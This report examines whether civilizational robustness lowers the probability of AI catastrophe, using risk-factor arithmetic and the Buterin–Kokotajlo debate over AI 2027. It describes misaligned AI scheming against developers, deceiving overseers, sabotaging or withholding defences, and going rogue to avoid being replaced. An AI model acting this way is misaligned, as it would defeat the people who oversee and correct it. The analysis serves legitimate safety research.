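# Does improving civilizational robustness reduce the probability of AI catastrophe?

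## The question and the terms it needs

Civilizational robustness is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to large shocks, whatever their source. Governments and companies began working on it long before modern AI. For example, health ministries stockpile vaccines, banks keep offline copies of their records, and nuclear powers maintain hotlines so that a false alarm does not start a war. Some researchers now argue that this work also lowers the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Others hold that this probability depends almost entirely on the AI systems themselves.

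Two versions of the next decade could have identical AI systems but differ in how well prepared society is. In one, offices and schools filter their air, hospitals and power grids run on secure networks, the great powers are on calm terms, and governments can act within days of a warning. In the other, none of this is true. This report asks whether an AI catastrophe is less likely in the better-prepared world, and by how much. A gap of ten percentage points would put such preparation near the centre of AI policy, while a gap of a tenth of a point would mean it has little to do with AI, though it might still be worth funding for other reasons.

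A background condition is a feature of the world outside the AI system and its developer, such as air quality, network security or relations between great powers. Sensitivity is how much the probability of AI catastrophe changes when a background condition changes. A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of catastrophe from other causes. Few people would put every sensitivity at exactly zero, so the dispute is mostly about how large the sensitivities are, which may vary greatly between conditions.

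The question concerns both existing AI and AI that nobody has built yet. At the end of 2026, the leading models work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. As recently as February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, found that coding agents could reliably complete only some tasks of about half an hour. It also reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in cyber operations, and that several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure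 in the United States, faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

### Four kinds of AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems, or people using them, cause deaths or loss of human control on a civilizational scale. It need not be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not enough to show that it could cause extinction. People live far apart and in different circumstances, so an argument for extinction also has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail.

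AI catastrophes come in at least four kinds, and background conditions bear on each of them differently.

Misuse means that people do harm with AI as their tool, for example by using it to help make a biological weapon, even though the AI may work exactly as its developer intended. The case for robustness is easiest to make here. An attacker with good instructions still has to obtain materials, find a laboratory, release the weapon and act faster than the public health response, and most of those steps involve institutions unconnected to the AI developer. However, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about a race between defensive and offensive technology, because biological weapons seem to them much easier to make than to defend against. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to frontier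 AI development.

AI takeover means that AI systems gain control of the world against the will of humans. It is an extreme form of what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. On their account, this requires AI that is capable of undermining human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. Developers largely determine the capabilities and the propensity. The environment depends on how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI can act through and what permissions people give it, and banks, armies and grid operators make many of those choices. On this standard account, the outside world therefore affects the risk of loss of control, but it is hard to determine how much it matters against a very capable AI. In February,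 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because agents still failed at longer tasks, though that reason has since weakened.

Much of the argument about takeover concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. MIRI asks readers to picture at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. No developer has shown such a system. A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority for one actor to overcome all others combined. Whether a superintelligence would have one depends partly on what the other actors have, but MIRI expects it to gain one very quickly.

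War between states counts as an AI catastrophe when AI causes or worsens it. For instance, a government that fears a rival's lead in AI might sabotage the rival's AI projects, and the rival might retaliate. This could happen even if every AI system involved did what its operators asked, so better-behaved AI would not by itself remove the danger, and relations between the states would matter more.

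People could lose influence gradually as AI takes over work and decisions throughout society, because they would lose the leverage that came from being needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this could end in existential catastrophe even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities. Institutions answer to people partly through formal controls and partly because they need people to take part in them, and AI could weaken both. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a related pathway, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until one critical event triggers the catastrophe. The hazard in that model is capable AI itself, which most people want, so prevention at the source is difficult. Protection has to come later, and it depends on how societies integrate AI and whether people who lose their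 jobs can still meet their needs. Loss of robustness is then part of the catastrophe itself, which makes cause and effect harder to separate than in a pandemic.

Barnett and Scher give a rough idea of how differently such risks can change. They rate four risks under each of four courses that governments might take with advanced AI: an internationally coordinated halt, a US national project that races for dominance, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Three of these risks closely match the kinds above. The fourth is lock-in, in which harmful conditions such as a global authoritarian regime become permanent. It overlaps with gradual loss of influence, although under lock-in some humans may remain firmly in charge.

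| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

On these ratings, switching from light regulation to a national project cuts the risk of misuse from high to low, raises the risks of war and lock-in, and leaves the risk of losing control unchanged. The ratings are weak evidence about any particular number, because they are the judgement of two researchers who favour a halt, and the four courses mix background conditions with rules for AI developers. But they give a good reason to distrust a single figure for a policy's effect on "AI risk", since it could hide large changes in opposite directions.

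### What robustness consists of

Bengio and colleagues devote a chapter to "societal resilience" against the harms of general-purpose AI. They divide it into the abilities to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. Civilizational robustness is the same set of abilities applied to shocks from any source.

A biological attack shows how the abilities differ. Companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps a society resist the attack before it begins. Early detection, contact tracing and quarantine help absorb it, so that essential services keep running. Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics speed recovery, and afterwards governments can adapt by strengthening international rules on biosecurity. The corresponding measures against a cyberattack might be stronger login checks, networks divided into isolated sections, offline backups,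 and a system for reporting incidents so that others learn from them. The categories overlap, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and one measure can serve several functions.

They judge current efforts to be "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is still at an early stage. For most measures, they found little concrete evidence of effectiveness in an AI context. Their examples come from precedents that did not involve AI, as does much of the encouraging evidence. Research on disasters, climate, health and business suggests that building resilience reduces vulnerability and improves recovery.

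How well that evidence applies to AI catastrophes probably depends on the measure. Quarantine interrupts the spread of a pathogen whether or not a language model helped someone design it, so experience from ordinary epidemics is relevant. But an AI system might deceive the person who approves its decisions, and success with ordinary software failures is weak evidence that human approval would work in that case.

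A weak system can also undermine a strong one that depends on it. Bengio and colleagues note that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. A country could likewise buy plenty of vaccine but fail to deliver it because a cyberattack had disabled its logistics.

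Funders have begun to pay for such work. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical solutions for AI resilience, without specifying how much will go to resilience. Other sums are far smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, offered up to £4 million in grants for projects to safeguard societal systems. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. One reason for underinvestment, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that everyone shares the benefits of resilience while only those who pay for it bear the costs.

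Robustness is difficult to measure. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose indicators of a society's vulnerability, its capacity to cope immediately after a shock, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. In a trial on Australia, they found useful data on biological risks but no cybersecurity index with usable detail. They also had no agreed ideal to compare Australia with, so they could identify gaps, such as weak stockpiling for health emergencies, but could not judge whether the country was resilient enough. Without a reliable measure of how much a background condition has changed, there is little hope of estimating how sensitive the probability of catastrophe is to that condition.

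### Lowering the chance and lowering the harm

Gandhi and colleagues follow common usage in treating risk as a combination of how likely a hazard is and how severe its impact would be. DNA screening makes a biological attack less likely. A vaccine stockpile may save lives after an attack without changing the number of attacks. Both kinds of measure can affect the probability of AI catastrophe.

An AI catastrophe is defined partly by its scale, so a measure that keeps a disaster small also makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack over some period is 10%, and that such an attack has a 30% chance of reaching civilizational scale. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then 3%. If filters and vaccines reduce an attack's chance of reaching that scale to 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 1%, even though an attack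 is as likely as before.

Protection can also change what an attacker tries. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responds to a widely read scenario in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He argues that defences could deter an AI takeover without guaranteeing humans a clean victory. An AI that already held a powerful position would have much to lose, so a high probability that its attack would at least partly fail could deter it. The argument assumes that the AI weighs its prospects in this way, and it is weaker if the AI can wait until success is nearly certain.

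Similarly, the people who would have to stop a dangerous AI may hesitate to order a shutdown that also cuts off power, payments or communications. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that leaders are more likely to take such measures in time if their society can withstand them. If so, preparation that looks like damage limitation would also lower the chance of the worst outcome. But the capacity to rebuild is worth less after an AI takeover than after a pandemic, because the AI systems in control could prevent rebuilding.

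### Who holds which view

Buterin, an advocate of defensive technology, describes the ease with which a leading AI could eliminate humanity as "a knob" that people can adjust. He wants much more effort to go into making the world less vulnerable, while still supporting alignment work (making AI behave as people intend) and a slower approach to superintelligence. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) centres on societal resilience, which it regards as the most neglected defence against AI risks, and treats alignment as only one part of a broad portfolio. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI hold in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence in conflict with humanity would win easily, which leaves little for defences to do. MIRI therefore wants a worldwide halt, which would itself require governments that can agree on it and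 enforce it. A review of the book in Lawfare lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

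## How a background condition enters the probability

### Ord's measure of a risk factor

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the idea of a risk factor a numerical definition in *The Precipice* (2020). He starts from total existential risk, the probability that some existential catastrophe happens over a period such as the next century. Then he lets one condition vary. It has a current value, a best value that the world could achieve and a worst value that it could fall to, and total risk differs between them. If X stands for existential catastrophe and the bar means "given", then:

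- what the condition contributes now = P(X | current value) − P(X | best value)
- how much it could still add = P(X | worst value) − P(X | current value)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that total risk is 16% today but would be 14% with the condition at its best and 24% with it at its worst. The condition now contributes two percentage points and could add eight more if it worsened. A funder who looked only at the two points would miss the main reason to care about the condition, which is to stop it getting worse.

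A security factor, unlike a risk factor, lowers risk as it increases. Ord's examples include strong institutions and peace between great powers. Some conditions fit neither label, because increasing them can lower risk at some levels and raise it at others. Economic growth may be one of them. A very poor world would struggle to pay for vaccines, while very fast growth could bring dangerous technology sooner.

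Ord explains the idea himself in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He imagines a button that rules out war between great powers for the next century, and asks how much total risk would fall if someone pressed it. The button changes one condition and whatever follows from it. Comparing peaceful countries with warlike ones would not give the same answer, because peaceful countries often differ in other ways, such as wealth.

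Contributions measured like this need not add up to 100%. If a certain attack can happen only during a war and only where laboratory security is poor, then ending war removes the whole risk, and so does securing the laboratories. Each condition contributes 100%, but once one has been removed, removing the other doesn't reduce the risk further.

### A large factor can leave a project little to do

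Ord's measure covers the whole distance between two states of the world, but a project usually covers only a tiny part of it. If a condition contributes two percentage points of risk and a project moves it a thousandth of the way to its best value, the project removes about 0.002 points, provided that risk falls steadily along the way. But the first improvements could matter most, or risk might not change until the condition passed some threshold. A project's effect is approximately the rate at which risk falls at the condition's current value, multiplied by how far the project can move the condition.

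Ord acknowledges the gap. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a factor can be very big, but almost everything affects it, so any one person's contribution is very small. He also called the whole idea dangerous, because people might use it to justify generic work on popular causes and neglect specific risks that few others work on. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four readers of the chapter on comparing risks, objects that Ord estimates the size of each risk but hardly tries to estimate how easily work would reduce it. The same gap affects risk factors, probably more severely, because a condition such as peace has so many causes.

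To measure sensitivity for AI, X has to stand for AI catastrophe alone. Peace between great powers could greatly lower total existential risk by preventing nuclear war, yet not change the chance of an AI takeover. Severity also has to be considered separately. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains that people can compare contributions to existential risk because existential catastrophes typically differ little in how bad they are. But AI catastrophes can differ enormously, since one might kill fifty million people and another might kill everyone. Two measures that reduce the probability of AI catastrophe equally may therefore have very different value.

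The estimates are also uncertain. Ord wrote that each of his risk estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, a range that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls surprisingly narrow. A risk factor's contribution is the difference between two such estimates, one of them for a hypothetical world. A factor's share of the total risk is somewhat more reliable, because an error in the total also affects the contribution. Ord's guess that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of existential risk could be roughly right even if his total is badly wrong.

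### Where a condition acts

The same condition can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the size of the risk it acts on. Ord illustrates this with climate change. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance of extreme warming, which would make extinction from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts that extinction risk at about one in 10,000 per century, so the possibility of extreme warming adds less than 0.005 percentage points. Now suppose that ordinary warming strains international relations enough to raise the risk from AI by a tenth. Ord puts the AI risk at about 10%, so the strain accounts for almost a percentage point, some two hundred times as much. He offered these figures as sketches and invited others to find worse combinations, but they show why someone who regards AI as the largest risk would look closely even at conditions that affect it only weakly.

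A condition can also affect the probability by several routes, and some may raise it while others lower it. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) describes three routes for rivalry between great powers. First, tension can hamper cooperation against other dangers and speed up work on new weapons. Second, war can cause a catastrophe directly. Third, war can weaken civilization so that it succumbs to the next disaster. Tension might also speed up work on defences, and poppinfresh was so unsure of its net effect that the numerical model omits the first route. The sensitivity is the sum over every route, so a model that includes only the easily quantified ones may put it much too high or too low.

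AI itself can also change a background condition before a dangerous AI system arrives. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that existing and near-term AI already acts as a risk factor. One of their examples is a growing sense of an AI arms race, which could discourage safety precautions, make armed conflict more likely and divert resources from other dangers. If AI is making a condition worse, work that only keeps it at today's level would still lower the risk compared with what would otherwise happen.

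### How hard the problem is and how well people respond

How much anything changes the risk from AI depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, which nobody knows. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) separates this difficulty from civilization's ability to handle it. The "problem profile" consists of technical facts that people cannot choose, such as which kinds of training lead an AI to scheme (hide its real goals from its developers while pursuing them) and how much performance developers lose by keeping an AI's reasoning readable. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which civilization would avoid failure, where failure means losing control of AI. Keeping control but giving up some of the main benefits of superintelligence does not count as failure.

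The overall probability of failure is a sum over all the levels of difficulty, written h:

P(failure) = Σ P(h) × P(failure | h)

Real problems differ in many ways, as Carlsmith notes, so a single scale from easy to hard loses information, but it still shows where a gain can come from. The table uses invented numbers for three possible worlds and assumes that better background conditions help only in the world where the problem is of middling difficulty.

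| World | Probability | Failure rate now | Risk contributed now | Failure rate with better conditions | Risk contributed with better conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 30% | 2% | 0.6 points | 2% | 0.6 points |
| Middling | 40% | 50% | 20 points | 30% | 12 points |
| Hard | 30% | 98% | 29.4 points | 98% | 29.4 points |
| Total | 100% | | 50% | | 42% |

The entire eight-point gain comes from the middling world. In the easy world people nearly always succeed anyway, so eliminating every remaining failure there would gain only 0.6 points. The hard world contributes the most risk, but by assumption better conditions do not reduce it.

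The gain therefore depends on how likely the middling world is. Someone who gives the hard world 85%, the middling world 10% and the easy world 5% gets a total risk of 88.4%, which the same improvement reduces by two percentage points. Swapping the probabilities of the hard and easy worlds lowers the total risk to 11.6%, but the improvement still removes two points. So a confident pessimist and a confident optimist could agree that background conditions change the risk little in absolute terms, although two points are about a sixth of the optimist's risk and a fortieth of the pessimist's. People who think the outcome could easily go either way have the most reason to care about background conditions.

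If better conditions also cut the 98% to 90%, total risk would fall by a further 2.4 points. The dispute over superintelligence centres on whether anything outside the AI system could have that effect. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and wants people to improve their chances even if it is. But he warns against demanding safety in every conceivable case. A policy built for a world in which every old phone could run a superintelligence, and any superintelligence could easily take over, might lead to coercive global control, with many harms of its own.

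Background conditions belong mostly on the competence side. Hardening, or making targets such as networks and laboratories harder to attack or exploit, directly limits what a rogue AI can do. Education and trustworthy courts act less directly, through the three security factors at the centre of Carlsmith's scheme. The boundary between competence and the difficulty of the problem is not always clear, however. How long a virus stays infectious in the air depends on its biology, but how far it spreads through an office also depends on the ventilation. Some of a problem's apparent difficulty may therefore come from surroundings that people could change.

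### Alternative means and required steps

The chance that an attack succeeds in any one world depends partly on what the attacker has to accomplish. Suppose an attacker, either an AI or a person using one, has three independent means of attack, each 50% likely to work, and needs only one to work. The attack fails only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so it succeeds with a probability of 87.5%. A defence that halves the success rate of one means lowers this only to 81.25%, because the other two are unaffected. Halving the success rate of all three lowers it to about 58%.

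If the attacker instead has to complete three steps, each 50% likely to work, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. Halving the success rate of any one step halves the attack's chance of success.

| | No new defence | One success rate halved | All three halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one means is enough | 87.5% | 81.25% | about 58% |
| All three steps are required | 12.5% | 6.25% | about 1.6% |

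In percentage points, halving one success rate removes the same 6.25 points in both rows. That is an accident of the 50% figure. Weakening one of several alternatives helps only when all the others would have failed, and weakening one required step helps only when all the others would have worked:

- gain from weakening one alternative = cut in its success rate × P(all the other means fail)
- gain from weakening one required step = cut in its success rate × P(all the other steps succeed)

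Against a very capable attacker, making a required step harder helps far more than making one of several alternatives harder. If the attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of three required steps, halving that chance for one step lowers the overall probability of success by more than 36 percentage points. If the three are alternatives, the same change lowers it by only 0.45 points. The order reverses against a weak attacker. At success rates of 10%, halving one alternative removes about four points, while halving one required step removes 0.05, because the attack would almost always have failed anyway. A defender who expects a powerful opponent should therefore look for steps that the opponent cannot avoid.

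Most plausible attacks combine both structures. Suppose an AI must first gain undetected control of enough computing hardware, with a 50% chance of success, and can then try three independent means of attack that each work half the time. The chance that at least one of the three works is 87.5%, so the AI's overall chance of success is about 44%. Halving the success rate of one means lowers this by about three percentage points. Halving the success rate of the first step lowers it by about 22 points, because every route depends on that step.

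Ord also estimates AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of required steps. He told Wiblin and colleagues that there is about a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future, which gives 10%. A condition that halved either probability would halve the result.

But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a product falls to zero whenever one factor does, so multiplying factors together assumes that every one of them is necessary. That assumption needs an argument for each route to catastrophe. For example, an AI's continued operation may not be necessary, because a single action can have lasting consequences after the system has stopped running. They also caution that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that route, but a claim about overall risk must also consider the alternative routes.

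### When defences fail together

The arithmetic so far assumes independence, meaning that defeating one defence does not change the probability of defeating the next. This assumption is doubtful for an intelligent attacker, because whatever lets it defeat one defence, such as skill at deception or at finding software flaws, may help it defeat the others.

Suppose that half of all possible attackers are strong and get past each defence 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and get past it 10% of the time. Averaged over all attackers, each defence still fails 50% of the time, as before. But an attack that must defeat three defences succeeds 36.5% of the time, nearly three times the 12.5% under independence. A fourth defence of the same kind would halve the risk under independence, but here it cuts the risk by only about a tenth, from 36.5% to 32.8%, because almost every attack that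 gets past the first three comes from a strong attacker.

When an attacker needs only one of several means to succeed, the same correlation helps the defender. The attacker's probability of success falls from 87.5% to 63.5%, because a weak attacker is likely to fail at everything it tries. Estimates that ignore correlation therefore overstate both the protection from stacked defences and the danger from a long list of possible attacks. Testing each defence separately would not reveal the correlation, because each defence would fail 50% of the time with or without it. Testers would have to send the same attackers against several defences.

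Defences can also fail together because they share a component, whoever the attacker is. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same AI models or infrastructure. Countries that share a policy can fail together too. poppinfresh suggests that Covid-19 could have been worse if every country had adopted a policy like the United States', and that a more divided world might in some ways be more resilient because its countries would make different mistakes.

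Reliable estimates of such correlations are scarce. As a check on total risk, Ord suggests calculating it as if the risks were independent, then fully correlated, then as far from coinciding as possible. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, lists this check among the ideas to examine. The method works for defences too. If three defences each fail half the time, the chance that all three fail is 12.5% if they are independent, 50% if they always fail together, and zero if their failures coincide as rarely as possible. Knowing how often each defence fails on its own therefore leaves the chance that all three fail very uncertain.

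### Prevention, response and resilience

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg apply the logic of required steps to human extinction in *Defence in depth against human extinction* (2020). A catastrophe has to start, grow to a global scale and then reach everyone, and a layer of defence stands against each stage. Prevention stops it from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive even if it does. Extinction requires all three layers to fail:

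P(extinction) = P(prevention fails) × P(response fails | prevention has failed) × P(resilience fails | both have failed)

The second and third terms are conditional on the earlier failures, so the formula does not assume that the failures are independent. Whoever fills in the numbers has to estimate how well hospitals would respond after an attack that had already defeated prevention, rather than how well they respond on average.

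In the earlier hypothetical AI-assisted biological attack, the probability of an AI catastrophe was 10% × 30%, or 3%. If an attack on that scale had a 5% chance of leading to extinction, the probability of extinction would be 0.15%. Halving the failure rate of prevention, response or resilience would halve the probability of extinction. But only prevention and response affect the 3%, because the event already counts as an AI catastrophe before resilience matters. A food reserve that keeps a small part of humanity alive could be very valuable without lowering the probability of AI catastrophe.

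Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers. One reason to do so is that the layers' failure rates multiply, so the same proportional cut in any layer reduces the overall risk equally. If the first halving of a layer's failure rate costs less than the second, spreading money across the layers reduces the risk more than concentrating it in one.

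They also discuss underlying risk factors, which are events or structural conditions that may weaken the layers without threatening extinction themselves. A broad background condition has an advantage over a narrow measure because it can affect several layers at once. If better institutions cut the failure rate of each of the three layers by a tenth, the probability of extinction falls by 27%, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.73. If each failure rate instead rises by a tenth, the probability rises by 33%.

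The model suits pandemics better than AI takeover. An AI that had deceived its overseers might already control the communications that a response would need, whereas a virus does not plan to disable hospitals. If response fails in 95% of the cases where prevention has failed, it removes only 5% of the remaining risk. The model fits gradual loss of human influence even less well, since that loss may have no clear start and may never produce an emergency that calls for a response.

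Sienicki and Sienicki keep a separate place for outcomes of that last kind. In their accounting, the recovery rate is the share of catastrophes after which humanity avoids every permanent loss, whether of human life as a whole, of the capacity for a viable civilization or of meaningful human influence. Then:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − recovery rate) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

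The recovery rate, meaning the share of catastrophes that humanity would recover from, can be misleading when considered alone. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, made up of 16 percentage points from disasters that humanity would recover from and four from disasters that it would not. The recovery rate is 80%. Better defences then reduce the recoverable disasters to four points and the unrecoverable ones to three. The chance of a catastrophe has fallen from 20% to 7%, and the chance of an unrecoverable one from 4% to 3%. But the recovery rate has also fallen, to 57%, which makes society look more fragile, because the defences prevented a larger share of the recoverable disasters than of the unrecoverable ones. Conversely, if a society permitted many more small disasters, its recovery rate could improve while its total risk rose.

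### What a claim about robustness must supply

Anyone who claims that robustness reduces the probability of AI catastrophe has to estimate what share of the risk is sensitive to the condition in question. In the example of the easy, middling and hard worlds, 20 of the 50 points of risk came from the middling world, so the sensitive share was 40%. This number depends on views about how difficult AI safety is and how AI catastrophes would happen, and we can learn little about either from ordinary disasters.

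The claim also needs the size of the reduction in risk within that share. Better conditions reduced the failure rate in the middling world from 50% to 30%, a cut of 40%. Multiplying the total risk by the sensitive share and then by the cut gives 50% × 40% × 40%, which is the eight points found before. Evidence of the cut alone, such as a trial in which a measure stops 40% of attacks, doesn't establish whether the benefit is eight points or a small fraction of a point. The cut is the easiest of these quantities to gather evidence on, because epidemics and cyberattacks happen without advanced AI. If the claim is about where to spend money, the evidence also has to describe the cut that a particular project could achieve.

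Finally, supporting the claim requires knowing the correlation between defences, because a trial normally measures one defence at a time. In the earlier example, a mixture of strong and weak attackers must get past three defences. If a new safeguard at one defence stops every weak attacker but no additional strong ones, that defence's average failure rate falls by a tenth, from 50% to 45%. If the defences failed independently, the probability of a successful attack would also fall by a tenth. With this mixture of attackers, it falls only from 36.5% to 36.45%.

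## The argument that background conditions do not matter against superintelligence

In the earlier example of easy, middling and hard worlds, better background conditions changed nothing in the hard world, but only by assumption. Some researchers argue that the assumption is correct when the opponent is a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

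1. A misaligned superintelligence would have many ways to defeat humanity.
2. It would find ways that the defenders had not foreseen.
3. AI would design or run the best defences, so a hostile AI could weaken them or hold them back.
4. Therefore, closing the routes that people know about would barely change the probability of AI takeover.

The argument does not extend to misuse or to war between states, since neither needs a superintelligence as the opponent.

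### Why closing known routes might not help

Yudkowsky and Soares titled the relevant chapter of their book "We'd Lose". On its companion web page, *Resources for Chapter 6* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "a dicey affair" to try to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky compares the situation to playing chess against a far stronger program, where a player can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. He also imagines sending the design for an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. People could build it exactly as drawn and still be surprised by the cold air, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature. An AI might likewise use facts about biology or the human mind that nobody has discovered.

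If so, a list of defences against named attacks covers only some of the AI's options, and blocking one attack does little to stop an AI with many good alternatives. But an AI whose moves are unpredictable can still lose. Chess players normally start with equal pieces, and a program that starts without its queen can lose to a strong human. Background conditions are a little like the starting pieces, and how much they matter depends on the gap in skill.

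Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points out that Yudkowsky and Soares stress in their book that nobody, however clever, can predict the details of some complex systems, yet they expect a superintelligence to master biology well enough to invent new forms of life rapidly. If living things are so hard to predict, even a superintelligence might need long experiments, which require laboratory space and give people a chance to notice. This objection weakens the claim that a superintelligence would win quickly and easily, but it doesn't refute it, since farmers bred better crops for thousands of years without being able to predict what any gene would do.

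In an earlier essay in the same series as *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith explains why having many routes to power matters so much. He compares an AI's best "rogue" option, which means seeking power against its developers' wishes, with its best alternative. The AI's choice depends on how satisfied it is with the alternative, how much it wants the power, and how much it dislikes the actions required and the prospect of failing. If the AI could take over the world very easily and by a very wide variety of methods, it would have no reason to fear failure, and if it disliked killing or lying, it could probably find a method that avoided them. A mild preference for having the power would then be enough for it to go rogue.

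An AI without such an advantage would have to weigh all four considerations, and people could influence each of them. Carlsmith thinks a superintelligence might well gain a decisive strategic advantage if AI capabilities rose very fast, but he does not think this is obvious.

### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

A dispute in July 2025 tested the argument against a detailed story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published *AI 2027* that April. In the worse of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain wrongly thinks it has aligned its AI. OpenBrain's AI and its Chinese counterpart eventually combine in a system called Consensus-1, which covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

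Buterin expects slower progress than the scenario describes, but accepts its speed for the sake of argument. His main objection is that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. The scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that in such a world, if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. He thinks a combination of such measures could stop airborne diseases from spreading, and that computer security will eventually favour the defender.

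He names three preconditions for these defences to work:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
- Consensus-1 does not dominate the supply of information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

He proposes protecting the last of these with AI that runs on people's own devices and is loyal to them, so a person facing a superhuman persuader has help from a slightly weaker AI analyst. He doubts everyone would have one in time, but thinks it is more realistic to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

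Buterin also hopes that partly effective defences would deter an attack, and Carlsmith's comparison shows when they could. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it values its present position at 80, it gains from attacking only when its chance of success exceeds 80%, so defences that cut that chance from 90% to 70% would deter it. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might value its position at only 5. It would attack whenever its chance of success exceeded 5%, so the same defences would not deter it. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) quote Toby Ord making a similar point, that a model that expects its developers to swap it out within months may go rogue as soon as it has any chance.

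Deterrence also fails against an AI with a decisive advantage. If defences only cut its chance of success from 99% to 98%, it would attack even if it had a great deal to lose.

### The reply that AI would withhold the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with comments and denied that the AI 2027 scenario was inconsistent. He imagined that during 2028 the leading AIs and their companies would buy, join with or crush their competitors. The scenario's advanced technologies would exist, but nearly all the AIs that developed them would be working towards the same misaligned goals. Nobody could give politicians a loyal AI analyst, because in this ending nobody learns in time how to make AI loyal to anyone.

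Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, made the most general version of the objection. In *AI 2027*, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and all the defences come from AI. Demski argued that if a defence would block a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or could produce a poor version. He thought Buterin's argument required a world with many more centres of power than the scenario describes. Even hundreds of AI companies might not be enough, because they would train their systems by similar methods on similar data.

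Kokotajlo also argued that a country could survive the first strike and still lose the war. Even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to beat an army of robots built in the world's two largest economies. He conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario and that slower AI progress would leave more room for defence. He also conceded that a rival with an aligned superintelligence could block any particular method of attack, though he expected no such rival to remain by then.

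Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, also asked why, if defensive AI tends to stay ahead, nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He noted that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast defences. These examples count against Buterin's expectation that people will deploy defences in time, but they do not suggest that the defences would fail if someone funded them.

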